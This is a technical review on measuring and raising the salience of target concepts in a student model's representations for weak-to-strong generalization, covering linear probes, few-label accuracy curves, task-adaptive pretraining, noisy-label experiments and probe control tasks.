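# Measuring and raising the salience of target concepts in a student model's representations

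## Weak labels, strong students and the meaning of salience

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels to become more accurate than that weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the term and the standard experiment. The experiment is a testable version of a problem in AI safety, which is that people may one day have to train systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. A small model stands in for the human and supervises a large one. In nearly all of the tests, the large model was more accurate than its supervisor. It is not obvious why, because training rewards the large model for agreeing with its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong.

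One explanation is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. By the end of it, a large model may already represent the concept behind the labels, such as whether an answer is correct, in a form that is easy to read out. Poor labels might then carry enough evidence to identify that concept. Researchers call such a concept salient. The term is vague, and Burns and colleagues themselves listed defining it well as an open problem.

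### The experiment and its score

Suppose the task is to judge answers to science questions. Each example pairs a question with one proposed answer, and the label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The experimenters have correct labels for the whole dataset. They split it in half, keeping examples that share a question in the same half, and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task, which changes its weights. The fine-tuned model, called the weak supervisor, then predicts labels for the second half. These predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong. A weak label can be a probability, such as 0.8, instead of 0 or 1.

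A larger pretrained model, the student, now fine-tunes on the second half with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. For comparison, the experimenters also fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. They score all three models against correct labels on test questions that none of them trained on. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

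PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling. The PGR is negative if the student scores below its supervisor.

Scores of 78%, 79% and 80% also give a PGR of 0.5, but the student's one-point gain could easily be noise. The ceiling can also move. If an extra training step lifts the student from 70% to 74% and the ceiling from 80% to 88%, PGR stays at 0.5 although the student has improved. Any method that makes a concept more salient is likely to raise the ceiling, since it should also help a model trained on correct labels.

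Many weak-to-strong experiments use another task, reward modelling. A reward model reads a conversation and a candidate response and outputs a single score. To compare two candidates, a function maps the difference between their scores to a number between 0 and 1, the probability that people prefer the second response. The model trains on human comparisons, and developers then use it to steer a chat assistant. In the weak-to-strong version, the small model's preference probabilities replace the human comparisons.

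PGR is still used, but a high score can overstate how well a method works in other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best, while a team of AI agents searching for new methods reached 0.97 in five days. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a preference dataset in Anthropic's production training system. It raised accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise.

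### Reading a concept out of a network

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous ones. The vector at a given layer, often the one for the last token, is the model's representation of the input at that layer. It is a list of typically thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person individually.

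Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a simple way to find out what information such a vector makes available. They freeze the model's weights, collect the representation h of many labelled inputs, and fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels. Here W is a table of weights, b is an offset, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probe compares a weighted sum of the numbers in h with a threshold. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures one place in the network without changing the network. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can rebuild the representation while the model learns the task.

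Probes are restricted to linear classifiers because a powerful enough classifier could work out the concept from the raw input by itself, and its success would reveal little about the model. A linear probe succeeds only where the earlier layers have done most of the computation needed to identify the concept. Alain and Bengio made this point with information theory. A later layer computes its output from an earlier one, so it can never hold more information about the correct label. Yet in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers, because the layers had made the information easier to use. Accessibility refers to this ease of use, meaning how accurately and with how few labels a concept can be read from a representation.

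Burns and colleagues also ran the weak-to-strong experiment with probes alone. They froze both models, trained only a linear classifier on each, and saw qualitatively similar results. This version is useful for thinking about salience because the student's representation cannot change, so any improvement over its supervisor comes from features the student already had.

### Why flawed labels could be enough

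A student can learn the right concept from bad labels if its representation already contains that concept. Suppose the weak labels are right 70% of the time, the errors are random, and the student represents both the target concept and one unrelated concept. Over 100 examples, the target agrees with about 70 labels and the unrelated concept with about 50, a gap of roughly three standard deviations. A student that picks whichever concept fits the labels better will almost always pick the target, and will then be right on the examples that were labeled incorrectly. A few hundred labels would be enough even if the student represented thousands of unrelated concepts. A model that had to construct the concept from those labels would be in a much worse position, because it could fit the errors as easily as the correct labels.

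The assumption that errors occur at random is weak, because real supervisors make systematic errors that depend on the content of the input. For example, a small model might label any answer that repeats words from the question as correct. If the student also represents this word overlap, the overlap may match more of the weak labels than the truth does, and the same selection process then picks the wrong concept.

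Recent evidence supports the part of the hypothesis that concerns representations. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that language models know, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal. They fine-tuned a model on some places (Paris goes with "crab") without telling it the rule, then tested whether it gave the right animal for other places. Across 70 kinds of fact, linear-probe accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with this generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The model's ability to state the original fact correlated less well, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling jointly for recall, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how common the places or people were in pretraining text. How easily a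 fact can be read out therefore seems to matter, beyond whether the model knows it. However, all the animal labels followed the hidden rule, so the experiment did not test tolerance of wrong labels.

Theoretical work mostly assumes the hypothesis. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts with a student that has already learned a hard skill useful across many tasks, and proves that weak labels can add the easier, task-specific part. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the strong model already knows which directions of its input matter for each task. Such proofs show that gains can follow if pretraining has supplied the right features, but they cannot show that pretraining has supplied them.

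*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three rival explanations from earlier theory: the student can express more functions than its supervisor, it trains under stronger regularization (pressure towards simple solutions), or its training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. None of these excludes salience, and several could operate at once. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, though. In a synthetic experiment in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), both models had little data for learning their representations. The larger model learned the worse representation and took the role of the weak model, while the smaller one became the strong model.

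### Accessibility and prominence

Whether a student learns the target concept from weak labels depends on what other concepts it represents. Even when the target is fully accessible, the student may learn a competing concept instead. Prominence here means a concept's standing relative to the other concepts that could explain the same labels.

A representation with two coordinates can show the difference. The first coordinate is +1 when an answer is correct and −1 when it is not. The second is +10 when the answer repeats words from the question and −10 when it does not. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe trained with correct labels for either property can read it with 100% accuracy, so by that measure the two are equally accessible. But word repetition accounts for 99% of the variance in the representation (a variance of 100, against 1 for correctness).

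The student is now trained on labels from a weak supervisor. The two properties agree for half the answers, and there the supervisor is always right. When they conflict, it follows the rival, word repetition, 80% of the time. Its labels therefore match the truth in 60% of cases and the rival in 90%. A student that learns the best fit to these labels follows the rival everywhere and scores 50% on the real task, below its supervisor's 60%. The ceiling is 100%, so PGR is −0.25. Nobody could have predicted this result from measurements of the target alone.

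Scale also affects what a probe learns first. If we swap the agreement figures, so that the labels agree with the truth on 90% of inputs and with the rival on 60%, a linear probe trained in small steps from zero weights still starts by following the rival. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of label and coordinate, which is 0.8 for the target and 2 for the rival. Multiplied by the coordinates themselves, these give relative contributions to the output of 0.8 and 20, so the rival determines the probe's answer on every input. With more training, and no penalty on large weights, the weight on the target becomes large enough for the probe to give the right answer.

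*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used datasets built this way, with a core feature that predicted 90% of the labels and a less predictive feature with larger amplitude. Linear models were relatively unbiased. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied on the larger feature more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. The bias was clear when the larger feature predicted 85% of the labels and had 64 times the amplitude of the core feature.

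Lopsided representations also occur in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two independent properties of a string of bits: the value of one bit, and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both perfectly. Because its outputs are linear functions of the last hidden layer, both properties were fully readable there. Yet the easy property, the single bit's value, accounted for far more of that layer's variance, and the two directions of greatest variance separated the inputs by that property alone. When the network was trained on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Variance is at best a partial measure of salience, which also depends on how well each concept agrees with the weak labels, but the experiment shows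 that accuracy is a poor guide to a concept's salience.

### Accuracy from a handful of labels

Probe accuracy with thousands of labels also doesn't show how few labels are enough, which is part of accessibility. A few-label curve measures this. To make one, one draws 5, 10, 20, 50 or more correctly labelled examples at random, fits a probe to them, and measures its accuracy on other examples. One then averages the accuracy over many draws and plots it against the number of labels.

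Two representations can reach the same height on this plot in very different ways. With enough correct labels, a probe reads the target perfectly from both the two-coordinate example and a version in which the rival runs only from −0.1 to +0.1. The results differ when a very simple probe has only 20 labels, ten per class. This probe averages the representations in each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. In the shrunken version, its accuracy is 100%. In the original, the class averages also differ along the rival coordinate unless both classes happen to contain equally many answers that repeat the question. An imbalance of even one answer decides the classification, because every new input lies ten units from zero along that coordinate. Exact balance occurs in about 18% of draws, so average accuracy is only about 59%. A prominent rival can therefore make the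 target less accessible even when every label is correct. The size of the effect depends on the learner, since a logistic-regression probe run to convergence would nearly always find the target from the same 20 labels.

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a general formula for the averaging rule. For two classes that vary in the same way, error falls as the following signal-to-noise ratio rises:

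SNR = ½S / √(1/(Dm) + O/m + O)

Here m is the number of examples per class, S is the squared distance between the class centres relative to the spread within a class, and D is the number of dimensions along which examples vary. O measures how much of that variation lies along the line between the centres. As m grows, the terms divided by m vanish and only S and O matter. Two representations with the same ratio of S to √O therefore end at the same accuracy, but at ten examples per class their accuracies can still differ widely because of the term 1/(Dm). In the two-coordinate example O is zero, so the error disappears as m grows, but shrinking the rival makes S ten thousand times larger.

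Real curves can even cross. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared three representations of handwritten digits by the loss of a probe, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer. With 60 labels, the best representation came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct digit images (loss 0.70), ahead of one trained on photographs of objects (0.88). With about 32,000 labels, the photograph network was best (0.05), and the compression network (0.13) was worse than even the raw pixels (0.10). Whitney and colleagues therefore preferred to fix a target loss and count the labels needed to reach it. Another option is to add up the loss along the curve, which gives the codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations.

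This leaves two questions. The first is whether measured salience predicts how much a student gains. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the two are loosely associated, since probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy both climb early in pretraining and then level off. But most of a model's abilities improve during pretraining, so a useful measure has to predict more than this shared trend. The second question is whether anyone can raise salience without correct labels. Probes and few-label curves need correct labels to measure salience, but the situation that motivates the experiment offers only weak labels and unlabelled text from the task.

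## Training on unlabelled task text before learning from few labels, from 2015

The idea of improving a model's representations without labels is older than the weak-to-strong experiment. From 2015, researchers who had many documents but few labels first trained a network to predict the documents' words, then trained it on the task. Most of them wanted better classifiers of film reviews or news stories and did not examine the representations, so applying their results to salience takes some interpretation. OpenAI later used the same step, which it called generative fine-tuning, for reward models, specifically to try to raise the salience of a concept.

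### Why predicting words can produce a concept

Suppose a film review has ten places where the writer chose either a word of praise or a word of complaint, and the writer was consistent. A network that ignores sentiment has to give each option a probability of one half, so its loss is one bit per choice, or ten bits in all. A network that tracks the writer's attitude has a loss of one bit on the first choice and almost none on the other nine. Training reduces the total loss, so it favours the second network even though nobody has labelled the review. Because the next clue may be fifty words away, this network has to carry the attitude forward in its internal state, where a probe can look for it.

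A review of 1,000 characters takes about 1,100 bits to encode at 1.12 bits per character, the rate that a network trained on reviews reached in 2017, so a saving of nine bits is less than 1%. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases saves more, so a network probably needs a lot of capacity and text before learning sentiment is worthwhile.

How many labels this saves also depends on the unlabelled text. In chemistry abstracts, the author's attitude predicts very little, so a network trained on them gains little from representing it. Correctness is harder to learn this way than sentiment. If a dataset lists questions with right and wrong candidate answers, representing the right answer helps a network predict the answer's words. But representing whether the answer just given was right helps only if later text depends on it, as a teacher's comment might.

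This argument does not require the network to store the concept in a form that a linear probe can read, so only experiments can show whether it does.

### From film reviews to a sentiment unit

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) first trained an LSTM, a network that reads text step by step and updates a vector as it goes, on unlabelled documents. It learned either to predict the next word or to read a whole document and then reproduce it. They then used the resulting weights to initialise a classifier and adjusted all of them by training on labelled examples. Their main test was on IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training examples. An LSTM with random starting weights misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews. Pretraining on document reproduction cut this to 7.24%, just below the best earlier result of 7.42%. Pretraining on next-word prediction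 gave 7.64% according to the paper's table and 8.98% according to its text.

Some of the benefit of pretraining had little to do with concepts. LSTMs were hard to train on long documents, and without pretraining the loss exploded when Dai and Le enlarged the network. On DBpedia, where the task was to sort encyclopedia abstracts into 14 categories, next-word pretraining cut the error from 13.64% to 1.50%. But an LSTM without pretraining reached 1.32% when they trained it to output the label at every step instead of only at the end, so most of the gain on that task came from easier optimization.

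The amount of text mattered too. Pretraining only on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of 10,662 short film reviews, did not help. The error stayed at 20.3% with the reproduction task and rose to 21.7% with next-word prediction. When Dai and Le added the IMDB reviews to the reproduction task, the error fell to 18.6%, and with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews it fell to 16.7%.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) took the first close look at what such a network represents, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, predicting one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They then fitted a linear probe for sentiment to the network's state at the end of each text, using a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, which helps when few features matter.

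On sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8% accuracy, against 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. Radford and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy with fewer labels, averaging over 100 runs. With about a dozen labels, it matched some earlier systems that had used the full training set of 6,920 labelled sentences, and with a few hundred it beat all the earlier systems.

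The reason turned out to be a single unit. A threshold on its value classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme and generated text, the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative to match. The network was therefore using the unit to predict text, as the argument about bits would suggest. The researchers called it an open question why sentiment had ended up in one unit. They guessed that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews, and that an LSTM's arithmetic, which updates each unit separately, encourages the network to represent a concept in a single unit. If the second guess is right, other kinds of network may spread equally accessible concepts over many units.

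Their results on Yelp, a set of business reviews, illustrate that information can be highly accessible in a representation but incomplete. The probe's accuracy levelled off after about ten labels, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. With the full dataset of 598,000 reviews, the probe reached 95.22%, slightly less than the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of words and phrases. As an explanation, Radford and colleagues suggested that product reviews contain little about hospitality, location or atmosphere, which matter in reviews of businesses.

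They also compared their network with an earlier model, Skip-Thought, which learned from novels by predicting neighbouring sentences. The review-trained network was much more accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (86.9% against 79.5%) and customer reviews (91.4% against 83.1%). It was only slightly better at separating subjective from objective sentences, and worse at judging how closely two image captions were related. This pattern would be expected if the training text determines which concepts form. The comparison does not establish this, because the two models also differed in architecture and objective, and the customer reviews almost certainly overlapped with the Amazon training text.

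### General pretraining first, task text second

Few tasks have 82 million relevant documents. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, reduced the need for them by having the model learn general language separately from the language of the task. In their method, ULMFiT, an LSTM first learns to predict words on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then does the same on the task's unlabelled text, and finally learns the task from labels.

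They found that careless training in the later stages erased what the model had learned in the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they gave lower layers smaller updates, dividing the learning rate by 2.6 for each layer down. They also raised the learning rate briefly before lowering it slowly, and in the last stage they unfroze the layers one at a time from the top.

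With 100 labelled IMDB reviews and no other task text, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the same 100 labels matched 10,000. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, 100 labels matched 2,000 without unlabelled stories and 5,000 with them. Adding unlabelled task text therefore increased the number of labels matched tenfold for sentiment, but only 2.5-fold for topic. One possible reason is that individual words already reveal a news story's topic, so the general model had less to gain.

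When Howard and Ruder used all the labels, the second stage still cut the validation error from 6.99% to 5.00% on IMDB and from 6.09% to 5.38% on AG News. Part of this improvement came from the special training schedule. On TREC-6, a set of about 5,500 short questions, continued training without that schedule slightly raised the error.

### Three explanations of a gain

If a model needs fewer labels after training on task text, the training may have made the target concept more accessible, but there are at least two other explanations.

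The model may simply have become better at modelling the domain's vocabulary, format and usual sentence patterns. This would make many concepts easier to learn, without helping the target concept more than the others. The easier optimization that Dai and Le saw is an extreme case, since it would help with almost any label.

The other possibility is that the text leaked answers. It might include the documents that researchers later test the model on, or it might state the labels, as when a film review ends with "9/10" or a question appears next to its answer.

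The difference matters for weak-to-strong generalization because a student with better knowledge of the domain may also represent more easily whatever misled its supervisor, such as word overlap between question and answer. The student would be more accurate when trained on correct labels, but no more likely to answer correctly where the supervisor's labels are wrong. A gain from leaked answers would disappear on questions whose answers nobody has written down, which are the ones that motivate the experiment.

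### Does the choice of text matter?

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of continuing to pretrain RoBERTa, a model that had learned from 160 gigabytes of text by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Domain-adaptive pretraining used between 2 and 8 billion tokens from a broad field, such as biomedical papers. Task-adaptive pretraining used only the task's own training texts, without their labels, and passed over them 100 times. To check whether additional training on any text would help, they also tested control models adapted to a field unrelated to the task. For a news task, for example, the control was a model adapted to computer science papers.

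| Task | No extra text | Relevant domain | Task text | Domain, then task | Irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
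| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Film review sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false detections, averaged over five runs. Training on irrelevant text lowered the score on five tasks, left one unchanged and raised two, so additional training by itself does not explain the gains. Some individual scores are uncertain because the test sets were small, with 139 examples for the citation task and 65 for the partisan news task.

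In a second control, Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the text of one task and then trained it on another task from the same field. Adapting to the medical abstracts lowered the score on chemical–protein relations from 81.9 without adaptation to 80.4. On the citation task, adapting to text from the other computer science task gave a score of 64.1, compared with 67.4 for the task's own text. Under the general-modelling explanation, neighbouring tasks should share much of the benefit, so these results are some evidence against it. They are not decisive, because 100 passes over a small dataset may themselves harm the model.

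The model's improvement at predicting words was also a poor indicator of its gain on the tasks. Domain training reduced RoBERTa's loss on held-out text by about 0.3 in both biomedicine and computer science, but the gains were 2.3 and 0.4 points on the biomedical tasks and 12.4 and 3.5 points on the computer science tasks.

The experiment closest to this report's setting used only 500 labelled medical sentences. The model scored 79.3 without adaptation and 79.8 after task-adaptive pretraining on the same 500 texts, a difference within the noise. Pretraining with the roughly 180,000 remaining texts, unlabelled, raised the score to 83.4, and training on domain text first raised it to 83.8. The best score with all the labels was 87.8. Gains of this kind evidently need much more text than there are labels, as Dai and Le had found on Rotten Tomatoes.

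In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained small models from random weights on only the task's own text, then trained them on its labels. One was ELECTRA, a model with 14 million parameters that learns to spot which words in a text have been replaced. Pretrained this way, it beat the standard version, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, on seven of ten datasets. One of the seven was PAWS, where the model judges whether two sentences with similar wording mean the same. Without any pretraining, the model scored 50% on PAWS, which is chance. It scored 97.5% after pretraining on the PAWS sentences, and the standard version scored 97.3%.

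Pretraining on the text of a different dataset often worked too, which weakens the case that word prediction made this concept learnable. In 88% of the pairings, it delivered more than half of the benefit of the standard model, even across tweets, news and forum posts. Krishna and colleagues concluded that much of the value of pretraining may come from the objective itself, possibly just from better starting weights, and that people may overrate the knowledge in large corpora. These results are consistent with the irrelevant-text test. Almost any text helps a model that starts from random weights, but RoBERTa already has whatever general benefit pretraining provides, so the choice of text becomes important.

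Pretraining on a task's own text does not always help. When Krishna and colleagues applied task-adaptive pretraining to the standard ELECTRA model, its score fell on four of the ten datasets. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. All of these experiments used small models and full sets of labels, and Krishna and colleagues cautioned that the results could change with scale.

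### Testing for leaked answers

Task-adaptive pretraining sometimes includes the unlabelled test documents, and some benchmarks encourage this. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, measured how much this practice inflates scores. For each of 25 classification tasks, he drew 50 or 100 labelled examples, a test set, and as many other unlabelled texts as there were in the test set. He compared three versions of the same model: one with no extra pretraining, one pretrained on the other texts, and one pretrained on the test texts. He repeated the draws between 20 and 100 times per task, fine-tuning 81,000 models in total.

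Pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model (BERT or GPT-2) and the amount of data. Pretraining on the test texts instead changed the average by less than half a point in either direction. The result was the same when Dubey trained Mistral 7B, a much larger model, on prompts without answers and then tested it with no labelled examples. Krishna and colleagues had earlier split datasets in half and found, similarly, that pretraining and fine-tuning on the same half had no consistent advantage over using different halves.

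Exposure to the test documents therefore probably does not explain most of these gains. But Dubey did not test the effect of leaked labels. A model could still benefit from training on a review that states its own star rating, or on a web page that gives the answer to a test question.

His figures also leave it unclear whether the gains come from concepts. GPT-2 improved by 3.8 points when it made a single pass over 50 unlabelled texts before training on 50 labels, and by 4.6 points with 500 unlabelled texts. A model can hardly learn a new concept from 50 short texts. It could get used to their length and format, or shift the emphasis among concepts it already has. The shift in emphasis would count as a change in salience, but accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show which of the two happened.

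### Unlabelled text against machine-made labels

Self-training is another way to use unlabelled documents. A teacher model learns from the few correct labels and labels the remaining documents, then a student model learns from the result. The process can repeat with the student as the new teacher. This resembles weak-to-strong training, except that the teacher and student are usually the same size.

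Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, compared five self-training methods with task-adaptive pretraining, using RoBERTa throughout. Task-adaptive pretraining was the safer choice. On Yahoo questions with 500 labels, it raised F1 from 65.4 to 68.8, while the best self-training method reached 68.0. It helped more when labels were scarce. The gain on IMDB was 3.6 points with 20 labels, 2.2 with 100, and 0.1 with the full training set. On AG News with 40 labels, however, F1 fell from 84.6 to 84.0.

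Self-training had the largest successes and the worst failures. With 20 labelled IMDB reviews, the best self-training method reached 94.4, about as good as training on all 23,000 labels (93.9), while continued pretraining reached only 86.9. RoBERTa must already have represented sentiment well enough to classify these reviews, but 20 labels were too few to pick it out reliably. Machine-made labels on the unlabelled reviews made up for the shortage.

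On SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews, four of the five methods fell to about 40 with 40 labels, while the same labels gave 74.7 without any unlabelled data. Continued pretraining reached 82.6. Shi and colleagues attribute such collapses to confirmation bias, in which the student learns the teacher's errors and passes them on. Self-training also did worse when the unlabelled text came from a different dataset. With 100 labels from SST-2 and unlabelled reviews from IMDB or Amazon, the two self-training methods they tested fell from 83 to below 50, while continued pretraining improved by about 4%.

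Shi and colleagues cite *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) as finding that self-training can work better when it starts from a task-adapted model. A self-trained student learns partly from wrong labels, so the method resembles the weak-to-strong case.

### Wrong labels instead of few labels

Almost all of this evidence concerns labels that are scarce but correct. Few experiments appear to combine continued pretraining with wrong labels. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct one in *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels*. They randomly corrupted the labels of AG News and IMDB, then fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, with and without task-adaptive pretraining first.

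When they flipped 45% of the IMDB labels, BERT still reached 80.1% accuracy without adaptation and 84.7% with it. If one treats the corrupted labels as a supervisor with 55% accuracy, adaptation raised PGR from 0.64 to 0.74. The results varied by three or four points between runs, so the size of this improvement is uncertain. On AG News with 70% noise, adaptation raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.6%. Adaptation also helped when combined with methods for handling noisy labels, which had mixed results on their own.

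These figures depend on early stopping, which means ending training when performance on a validation set stops improving. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained until the loss converged, past the early stage in which pretrained models resist wrong labels, adaptation lowered accuracy at high noise levels. On AG News, accuracy fell from 61.6% without adaptation to 54.8% with it at 60% noise, and from 43.8% to 36.6% at 70% noise. Perhaps the adapted model distinguished individual news stories better and could memorize their wrong labels more easily. The experiment did not test this, but a representation can make correct labels easier to learn without making wrong ones harder to learn.

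Random label corruption is also easier to handle than systematic errors. Zhu and colleagues included two news datasets in African languages, Yorùbá and Hausa, whose labels came from simple rules that make systematic errors. One rule, for example, assigned a story to the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. With early stopping, adaptation raised accuracy from 64.7% to 69.6% on Yorùbá and by less than one point on Hausa. Training to convergence did not reverse the effect on Yorùbá, where adaptation still raised accuracy from 63.9% to 66.8%. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but it is a single dataset, and a word list differs from a small language model as a source of errors.

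### Larger models, forgetting and probes before and after

Most of the models above are very small by 2026 standards, and how far their results carry over to a large model depends partly on how much of the task's domain was already in that model's training text. Gururangan and colleagues expected larger gains where a domain's vocabulary differed more from that of RoBERTa's training text, and domain training did not improve results on news topics, which RoBERTa's training text already covered well. By the same logic, a model trained on most of the public web should gain little from more film reviews, and more from private records or specialized formats. Dubey's result shows that Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, could still benefit from ordinary classification text, at least when the text included the instructions and the possible answers.

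Training on task text can worsen a model's results on neighbouring tasks, as in the experiments on RoBERTa, but those results don't show whether the model has lost a concept or merely stopped using it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two possibilities as a slower drift of the representations and a fast suppression of behaviour. It uses an artificial language built from rules and fine-tunes a model on text that leaves out some of the rules. A linear probe is trained to read a hidden symbol from sequences that follow the remaining rules, then tested on sequences that express the same symbol through an omitted rule. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the omitted rule, and does so in the same way as the others. A similar design could show whether training on task text damages concepts that aren't needed for that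 text.

The most useful way to measure salience would be to probe the same model before and after it trains on unlabelled task text. Most of the studies above report only accuracy after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can itself change the representation. Researchers have begun to study the representations themselves, as in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025). *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) probes models adapted to detecting dementia from speech, and includes a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. This control shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorize.

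*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also compared models before and after training, in this case on preference data. It fitted probes for human preferences to several model families, and in most cases accuracy before and after training differed by less than 3%. Accuracy was about 75–80% on one dataset and 58–62% on another, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. Most of what the probes could read was therefore present before the preference training. On the second dataset, though, accuracy was already close to the limit set by human disagreement, so it had little room to improve.

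A probe's accuracy can stay the same while the underlying representation changes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) adds noise to a model's activations and measures how much is needed to make a trained probe fail. During pretraining, a probe for morally loaded words began to work after about 1,000 steps and its accuracy soon levelled off, but its tolerance of noise was still changing at step 36,000.

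Separating the three explanations would therefore require more than one accuracy figure. Researchers could fit probes with few labels, before and after the training on task text, for the target concept and several unrelated concepts from the same domain. In film reviews, the target might be sentiment, and the unrelated concepts might include genre and the film's decade. Equal gains on all of them would suggest better general modelling, while a larger gain on sentiment would suggest that this concept had become more accessible. The test reviews would have to be new and contain no star ratings.

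## From probe accuracy to the cost of reading a concept, 2016 to 2021

A probe's accuracy is an awkward measure of salience because it depends on the kind of probe, the number of labels and the network's architecture, as well as on what the model has learned. Alain and Bengio saw the effect of architecture in 2016, when they probed a small, untrained image network with random weights. The probes' error on handwritten digits fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% on the network's layers. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit any labels, which would make its accuracy meaningless.

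Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed these worries into two objections to probe accuracy. They then proposed measuring how much data or effort it takes to read a concept, which is closer to what accessibility means.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. The probe received the vector for one word in a sentence and chose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word from its vector and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity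 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a lot. The usual way to restrain probes was dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help.

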